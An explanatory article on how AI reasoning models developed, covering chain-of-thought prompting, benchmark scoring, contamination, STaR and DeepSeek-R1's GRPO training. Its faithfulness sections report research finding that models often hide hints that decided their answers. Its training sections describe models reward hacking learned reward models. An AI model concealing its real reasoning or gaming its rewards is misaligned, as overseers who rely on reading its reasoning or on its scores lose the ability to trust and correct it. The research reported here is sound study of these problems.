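# Progress in AI reasoning models from chain-of-thought prompting to AIME, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath

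## What is a reasoning model, and how is its progress measured?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024, and two years later most leading AI systems work this way. Developers and outside testers measure the models' progress largely with benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. Much of the debate about how well the models reason has focused on three benchmarks: AIME, an American school mathematics contest; ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract grid puzzles; and FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems.

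### How a language model reaches an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and companies charge for model use by the token. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, favouring the likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Because the choice usually involves some chance, the same model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next.

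Each round involves roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that has to answer straight away has only a handful of rounds to find the answer, however hard the question is. Writing down intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought, gives it more rounds, and each later round can use the results of the earlier ones. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a sample question with a bare answer, the model replied 27. When the sample answer showed its arithmetic, the same model, without retraining, wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

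Reasoning models learn this behaviour in training, so they don't need an example in the prompt. Every language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Further training on instructions and on people's ratings of its replies produces an ordinary chat model. A chat model can write a chain of thought on request, but little of its training was aimed at making that chain lead to a right answer. Reasoning models are usually made by adding a stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries many problems, an automatic checker grades each result, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct results more likely.

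The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's template had the model put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The first experiment rewarded the model for correct answers and for following this format, but not for the content of its reasoning. As training went on, the reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model checked earlier steps and tried alternatives more often. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes similar habits in o1, which learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when the current one was failing.

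A chain of thought reads like an account of how the model found its answer, though it may be incomplete or misleading. Wei and colleagues left open the question of which computations produce an answer. OpenAI hoped to monitor o1 by reading its chains of thought, but only on the assumption that they are faithful and legible. It chose to show users a summary instead of the raw text.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Longer chains of reasoning use more of it. Most companies now let users adjust it through a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model may think before it answers. According to Real Python's *reasoning model*, the major vendors offer this setting on their general-purpose models and count the hidden reasoning against the output budget. "Reasoning model" therefore now describes a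 way of running a model almost as much as a separate kind of model, and a test score means little without the effort setting used to produce it.

### How a benchmark works

A tester runs a benchmark with software that sends each problem to the model, usually through the company's online interface, picks the final answer out of the reply and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of problems that the model got right. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, sets the prompt, tools, memory and budget. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, for example, the research group Epoch AI describes a harness that lets the model run Python code, makes it submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens and cuts it off at a million. Other harnesses add a refinement loop, which repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it against feedback and revises it.

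These choices can change a score substantially. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Simple question-and-answer tests are less sensitive. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model on a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on such a small test. Marking rules also affect scores. Some weak models have scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on that science test because they did not put their answers in the required format.

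Scores on small tests are noisy because each question carries so much weight. On a 15-question test, one question is worth almost seven percentage points. To reduce this noise, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on its own AIME-style test and averages the results. Averaging evens out random variation between runs, but it doesn't broaden the range of mathematics that 15 questions can cover.

### One model, several scores

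Testers can score repeated runs in several ways. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and testers often estimate it by averaging over many attempts. Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. Under majority voting, also called self-consistency or consensus, the tester samples many answers to each question and grades only the most common one.

Suppose that a model makes five attempts at each of four problems, and that on problem C its four wrong attempts all give the same wrong number:

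| Problem | Correct attempts out of 5 | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100% | solved | right |
| B | 3 | 60% | solved | right |
| C | 1 | 20% | solved | wrong |
| D | 0 | 0% | unsolved | wrong |
| Whole test | 9 of 20 | 45% | 75% | 50% |

The model and the problems are the same in every column, yet the score is 45%, 75% or 50%. The gap between pass@1 and pass@N can widen greatly as N grows. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 20%, that chance is 67% for five attempts and 99% for twenty.

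Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts is correct, even if the model can't tell which one. It therefore measures what a model could deliver to someone able to check every attempt, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. Majority voting needs no such check, but it fails when a model makes the same mistake consistently. In a single announcement, OpenAI gave three AIME results for o1, each higher than the last: one for a single sample per problem, one for the consensus of 64 samples, and one for the best of 1,000 samples as ranked by a learned scoring function. Differences between one company's consensus figure and another's pass@1 can therefore reflect the procedures as well as the models.

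### How tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI said it turned to AIME in 2024 because recent models had saturated two older sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) used a looser criterion, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80%. Of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, 27 had passed that mark, and 60% of the remaining 25 had come out only in 2025. Deveci and Ataman expected many of those to become saturated within a year or two. Such benchmarks usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take a human expert several hours, and by May 2026 Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) was calling that design obsolete.

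High scores can also come from contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or close variants of them. Models are trained on huge amounts of web text, where published problems soon appear with their solutions. Deveci and Ataman note that usually nobody knows how much of a test's saturation comes from better models and how much from contaminated data.

One defence is to use problems written after the model's training ended. Another is to keep a private set of problems that the organisers never publish. But most leading models run only on their makers' computers, so a tester has to send the problems there. The organisers of ARC-AGI-2 therefore test such models on a semi-private set, which is unpublished but could leak, and keep a separate set fully private. Scores can also reveal a little about hidden problems. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025)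 estimates that contests on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 had disclosed some 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and entrants could use each score as a small hint about which approaches worked on those tasks.

### The three tests

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour exam of 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs it and invites students who did exceptionally well in an earlier round. The exam has had two versions a year, AIME I and AIME II, so a model's score for a given year often covers 30 questions.

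ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some unstated change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues designed the puzzles to need no specialised knowledge and to be easy for people but hard for AI. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the sets used for scoring.

FrontierMath is a set of 338 original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. The base set, Tiers 1–3, has 295 problems and starts at undergraduate level, while Tier 4 has 43 research-level problems. The model returns its answer as a short Python function so that a computer can check the result, but nobody grades the reasoning behind it. Epoch AI, which developed the test with funding from OpenAI, released a corrected version in June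 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Scores on the original version (v1) and the corrected version (v2) are not directly comparable.

None of the three tests requires a proof. Testers need people to grade proofs unless the proofs are written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step.

An average of a model's percentages on AIME, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath would mean very little. A model that scores 50% on ARC-AGI-2 fails half of a set of puzzles that people without special training can solve, while a model that scores 50% on FrontierMath solves well over a hundred problems that would each take a specialist hours. One question is worth almost seven points on a single AIME paper, but one problem is worth only about a third of a point on FrontierMath's base set. A saturated test also adds nearly the same amount to every strong model's average, which shrinks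 the differences that the other tests still show. Tools, budgets and numbers of attempts vary between tests, and often between reports on the same test. It is safer to compare models on one test under the same conditions.

### A short timeline

- 2022: Wei and colleagues, at Google, show that large language models solve more problems when the prompt contains worked examples with the steps written out.
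- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases an early version of o1 and reports that its accuracy rises both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases *DeepSeek-R1* to the public, together with a description of how it trained the model.
- November and December 2025: Google announces Gemini 3 on 18 November, in Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 follows later that month and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December. By the end of the year the best scores stand at 100% on AIME, just over 50% on ARC-AGI-2 and about 40% on the base set of FrontierMath v1.
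- December 2026: the leading public models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Google made the last of these generally available on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). A day earlier Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had reported that its new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, putting it into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours.

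## What did chain-of-thought prompting achieve in 2022, and why does writing out steps help?

By 2021, making language models larger had improved them at many tasks, but they still did badly on arithmetic problems that take several steps. A common test was GSM8K, a set of 8,500 human-written school word problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Cobbe and colleagues set aside about 1,000 problems as the test and trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on the rest. They projected, very roughly, that a model would need 10^16 parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) to solve 80% of the test. That is about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

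In the same experiments, model size did not appear to be the only obstacle. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write out full solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone.

### Worked examples in the prompt

In 2022, Wei and colleagues got a much larger improvement without training the models. Language models could already pick up a task from a few examples at the start of the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. Wei and colleagues kept this technique but changed what the examples contained. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now.

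- Without steps, the example answer is just "The answer is 11."
- With steps, the example answer first works out that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls, then that 5 + 6 = 11, and only then gives the answer.

Eight such examples, all written by hand, came before each test question, and the model continued in the same style. These were the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
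|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM (Google) | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | not stated | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The previous best score, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model trained on thousands of GSM8K problems, with a second model to pick out its most promising solutions. The largest PaLM model slightly exceeded that score with eight examples and no extra training.

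Chain-of-thought prompting didn't help small models and often made them worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for gains at around 100 billion parameters, although the method had already tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. The gains also depended on how hard the problem was. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on a set of one-step problems with or without writing out steps. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, writing out steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

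Writing out steps helped even when the examples were worded differently. LaMDA's score varied when other people wrote the worked solutions or when the examples came from GSM8K's training problems, but it always stayed well above its score without steps. Some tasks were more sensitive to who wrote the examples. When the model had to track whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, one writer's examples produced 99.6% accuracy and another's produced 71.4%.

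### "Let's think step by step"

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were not essential. They gave the model only the question and the phrase "Let's think step by step". After the model wrote out some reasoning, they sent the whole text back with a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model would finish with an answer they could mark.

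Adding this one sentence, which contains no mathematics, raised the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's score from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith. Eight worked examples did better, at 48.7% and 93.0%, but the sentence alone produced most of the benefit, so the model must already have had much of the ability it needed. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also notes that worked examples help even when the reasoning in them is wrong. The examples therefore seem to work largely by getting the model to write steps, and much less by teaching it how to solve the problems.

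Some of the reported gains were smaller than they looked. Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy on the coin problem rose from 12.8% to 91.4%. Guessing should get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the low starting score probably reflects answers in the wrong form. When they used a different phrase to request the answer, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 87.8%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, thinking step by step lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

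### Why written steps help

Wei and colleagues tested three simple explanations for why steps help, using the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, which solved 6.5% of GSM8K without steps and 14.3% with them. One test checked whether the model just benefits from producing more tokens before it answers. It wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and scored 6.4%. Another checked whether writing about the problem brings relevant knowledge to the surface. The model gave its explanation after the answer and scored 6.1%, so neither change improved on the score without steps.

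The third possibility was that only the equation matters. When prompted for only an equation, the model scored 5.4%, and one of its failures shows why. In the problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table-tennis session and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. Prompted for only an equation, the model multiplied the 25% by the 20 minutes and answered 6. When it wrote out the steps, it first found that 25% more than 4 is 5, then added 4 and 5 to get the correct total of 9.

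So the steps have to come before the answer and contain intermediate results. The most developed explanation is based on the structure of the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models. A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. It can do many calculations in parallel within one layer, but a calculation that depends on the result of another generally has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent calculations the model can do in sequence before it produces a token. Written intermediate results get around this limit because each one goes back into the first layer as input for the next pass, whereas a row of dots contains no result to reuse.

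Shuffling cards is a good example of a calculation that has to go step by step. Suppose that five cards start in the order A B C D E:

| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cards | B A C D E |
| Move the last card to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the second and fifth cards | E D A C B |
| Reverse the whole row | B C A D E |

Someone who writes down the new order after each shuffle needs only the latest order and the next shuffle to continue. To give the final order straight away, a solver has to combine all the shuffles internally. It can do this faster by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles. But the number of rounds grows with the number of shuffles, while the number of layers in the model stays the same. Addition is easier because the order of the numbers doesn't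 affect the total, so a transformer can count how often each number occurs and work out the sum from the counts.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply chains of permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With the partial results written out, the models learned the task well. The written steps also gave the models more information to learn from, so the researchers trained another group to predict the same partial results without being able to read them back. That group did worse, especially when the models had few layers, so at least part of the advantage came from reusing the results rather than from the richer training data.

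Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. In the proof, each written token records the output of one gate, and later steps look up the outputs they use as inputs.

How much a model gains depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of n tokens:

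| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more; still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed set of states can compute, including the order of the shuffled cards |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

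Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and computer scientists often use it as a rough definition of what is practical to compute. A chain of thought thus adds a great deal of computational power if it grows with the problem, but almost none if it is only a few tokens long. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reaches much the same conclusion and adds that a transformer with no limit on its chain of thought can simulate any computer program.

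These theorems are about idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which the model looks up earlier tokens, and a small change to the standard design. The limits on models without steps also rest on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The main limitation is that the theorems prove only that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them or that a model writing ordinary English uses its steps in this way. The theory explains why written steps can help, but it can't predict how much they will help a particular model on a particular test.

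### Where steps help and where they don't

If written steps help mainly by supporting long calculations, they should help most on problems that require calculation. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, drawn from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

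Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, up to 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. They also separated planning a solution, such as turning a story into equations, from carrying it out, and found that most of the benefit was in carrying it out. But models did even better when they wrote the plan and an ordinary computer program did the calculation.

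More recent work confirms the pattern but raises doubts about the size of the gains. Measuring them requires a score for the model without a chain of thought, and modern models often write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had done nothing to prevent this. They tested 29 models using two ways of getting answers without a chain of thought. In the first, they only asked for a bare answer, and on two mathematics tests the models wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time. In the second, they began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens. The difference was especially clear for Qwen4-Max, a strong commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, a chain of thought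 raised its score by 2.7 points over the requested answers, but by 16.0 points over the forced ones.

Many published figures may therefore understate what written steps contribute. The original 2022 results are probably less affected, because the comparison prompts included examples that gave only the answer. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples in a prompt for GSM8K, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Sprague and colleagues also checked in their own experiments that direct answers came early in the output, though their survey of other papers depended on those papers' methods. The contrast between subjects has held up. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues measured a median gain of only 0.7 points.

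The size threshold seen in 2022 no longer holds. None of those 29 models had more than 35 billion parameters, yet on the competition questions they tended to answer at length, they got 17.7% right when forced to answer immediately and 46.9% with a chain of thought. One likely reason smaller models now benefit is that developers include written reasoning in training.

The benefits of training models specifically to reason also vary by task, but less consistently. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models of equal size trained on either ordinary answers or answers with reasoning, and found that reasoning helped most on mathematics and open-ended tasks. A reasoning model with 3 billion parameters beat an ordinary one with 14 billion on open-ended mathematics questions. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no consistent advantage on tests about what other people believe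 or intend. Reasoning models led on one such test, ToMBench, but scored lower than their ordinary counterparts in every pairing on another, ToMATO. Extra thinking can also hurt performance on simple tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, one Qwen model was worse at recognising palindromes with its thinking mode on.

The 2022 instruction to "think step by step" is much less useful with reasoning models, since they write out steps anyway. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that it brought these models marginal gains and made them take 20–80% longer.

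### Do the written steps show what the model computed?

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's GSM8K solutions that had correct answers and judged the reasoning sound in all but one or two. In one exception, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go to eat, and the question is how many are left. The model worked out that each group had 12 penguins, never did the subtraction, and answered 12, which is correct by coincidence. Such accidents are rare when the answer can be any number, but much more common on multiple-choice questions. Even sound reasoning may not show how the model found its answer, because the model might have reached the answer in another way and written the steps to accompany it.

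Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that chains of thought are often unfaithful. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, they added hints at a particular answer to prompts. The hints changed the models' answers substantially, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

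Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the same idea to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, which was sometimes correct and sometimes deliberately wrong. One kind of hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*. When the models used a hint, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports lower rates of 20% and 29% for potentially harmful prompts, and says the models also disclosed hints less often on harder questions.

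This is strong evidence that a chain of thought can leave out something that decided the answer. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought in general, because a hint supplies the answer and makes the reasoning unnecessary. The researchers' summary of the study limits its conclusion about monitoring partly for this reason. On a long enough series of card shuffles, by contrast, the theory implies that a model can't reach the answer reliably without intermediate steps, so it has to carry out part of the computation in the written text.

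Later experiments support that distinction. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, after each step, how likely the model was to reach the right answer. Without a hint, a typical response contained at least one step that lastingly changed this probability by 10 percentage points or more, but most responses with a hint contained no such step. In one example, the model was almost certain to answer correctly from the start, and nothing it wrote afterwards made a difference.

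The results may also depend on the model and on which text the researchers examine. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier hint test in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although that test used only one kind of hint. It also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the reply users see. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that silence about a hint is a poor measure of faithfulness, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

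Another approach is to test how much the answer depends on each step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this for 16 leading models, on tasks that included GSM8K and judging whether a film review is positive. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer, which may be partly because a strong model can answer easy questions without working anything out. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, 74–88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, and hardly any single step was enough to recover the answer. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, the share was 24%. Using a reasoning mode did not always raise the share. On the film reviews, only 1.4% of Grok 4's steps were necessary in its reasoning mode, less than in its ordinary mode.

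## How were models trained to reason, and did training add new ability?

Prompting can bring out reasoning that a model is already capable of, but it doesn't change the model. The next step was to train models on worked solutions, but people had to write them, which was slow and expensive. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoided most of that work by having the model write its own solutions.

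### Training on the model's own solutions

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, starts with about ten worked examples and a large set of problems with known answers. It then repeats a loop until accuracy stops rising:

1. The model attempts every problem and writes out its reasoning.
2. A program discards the solutions with wrong final answers.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the remaining solutions, which means training it further to produce text like them.
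4. The newly trained model makes the next round of attempts.

Nobody has to write or check the reasoning. But the model learns nothing from problems it gets wrong, so progress ends once it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the answers to the problems it had missed and asked for reasoning that led to them. They removed these hints before adding the solutions to the training data, as if the model had solved the problems unaided. This supplied harder examples, but it also trained the model on reasoning written to fit a known answer.

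The STaR paper tested its method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples, 60.0% after training to answer directly and 72.5% after STaR. A model 30 times larger, trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On adding numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5% after 16 rounds of STaR, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on 10,000 sums that didn't show the intermediate steps.

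Training a model only on its right answers is a simple form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues showed that STaR approximates a policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts a model so that rewarded outputs become more likely. Later methods also trained on the wrong answers, making them less likely.

### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

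Checking only the final answer lets through solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning. The alternative is to judge every step. Lightman and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), compared the two approaches by training reward models, which score solutions, and using each to pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems. Models trained on judgements of each step picked better solutions than those trained on judgements of the outcome, whatever the amount of training data. The best step-level model reached 78.2% on MATH, according to *TextualVerifier* (2025).

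Outcome training worked noticeably better when a large reward model judged each solution than when a program compared the final answer with a key, so the size of the advantage depended on how outcomes were judged. Lightman and colleagues thought that MATH probably exaggerates the weakness of answer keys, because it gives too much weight to right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

Picking among finished solutions is also easier than training a model to produce them. During training, a model can learn to write text that earns a high score without being good reasoning, which is called reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this as the reason for not using step-level reward models as the main source of reward. Checking final answers against an answer key is much harder to exploit, but it does little to reward good reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important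 Reasoning* (2026) found that answer-level rewards alone do not ensure that the written reasoning determines the model's answer, or that another model could reach the same answer from that reasoning.

In September 2024, OpenAI credited reinforcement learning for o1's reasoning and AIME scores but did not publish its training method. DeepSeek published its own method four months later, which relied on rewards for correct final answers.

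### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek's first experiment produced R1-Zero. The model started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on worked solutions, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model might discover.

DeepSeek's reasoning problems covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could check every answer. The 26,000 mathematics problems ranged from regional contests to international olympiads but excluded proofs, which are hard to check automatically. A mathematics answer scored 1 if it matched the key and 0 otherwise, while code had to pass a set of tests. DeepSeek added an equally weighted reward for correct formatting. It didn't use learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them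 in long training runs.

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm scores each answer against the rest of its group. If answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage A_i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

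Suppose that the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Other groups of four work out as follows:

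| Right answers out of 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A rare success or failure within a group has a strong effect. When all four answers are right or all four are wrong, they score the same and the group has no effect, so GRPO, like STaR, can't learn from a problem that the model never solves. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training can also reinforce mistaken steps in an answer that turned out right.

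The full formula limits how far each update can go. Let ρ_i be the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the average over the group of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D_KL

The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the model gains nothing from making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before. D_KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over the run.

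An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a similar formula but estimates the expected reward with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO saves that memory by using the group's average reward instead. But it often needs far more answers per question, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with common default settings but nearly as well after tuning, so GRPO's main benefits are that it needs less memory and less tuning.

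### What changed during training

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its final score with majority voting was 86.7%. DeepSeek's paper originally reported a final pass@1 of 71.0%, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) quotes. The 77.9% figure comes from a revised version that later appeared in *Nature*.

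Most of R1-Zero's later improvement on MATH came from hard problems. The benchmark has five levels of difficulty, and R1-Zero soon reached 90–95% on the lowest three. On the highest level, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The model's answers grew much longer during training, partly because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Both length and accuracy jumped after that change, though DeepSeek attributes the growth in length entirely to the model's own adaptation. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common over the run. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Partway through one solution, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over an equation.

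R1-Zero developed these habits without a stage of training on human demonstrations, but reinforcement learning may not have created them from nothing. DeepSeek reports that the base model was trained on web data containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, and on a significant amount of step-by-step reasoning.

### From R1-Zero to R1 and smaller models

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four further stages. The table also gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model compares general-purpose replies:

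| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| 1. Fine-tuning on thousands of readable chains of thought | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| 3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

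R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability, and the later training stages mostly made the model more useful in other ways. On a Chinese olympiad, R1 scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%. In the last stage, DeepSeek limited rewards based on human preferences to the final 400 of 1,700 steps because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

R1 also scored 75% on AIME 2025, which took place after its release, so the problems can't have been in its training data. DeepSeek acknowledged that the data might include problems from older tests.

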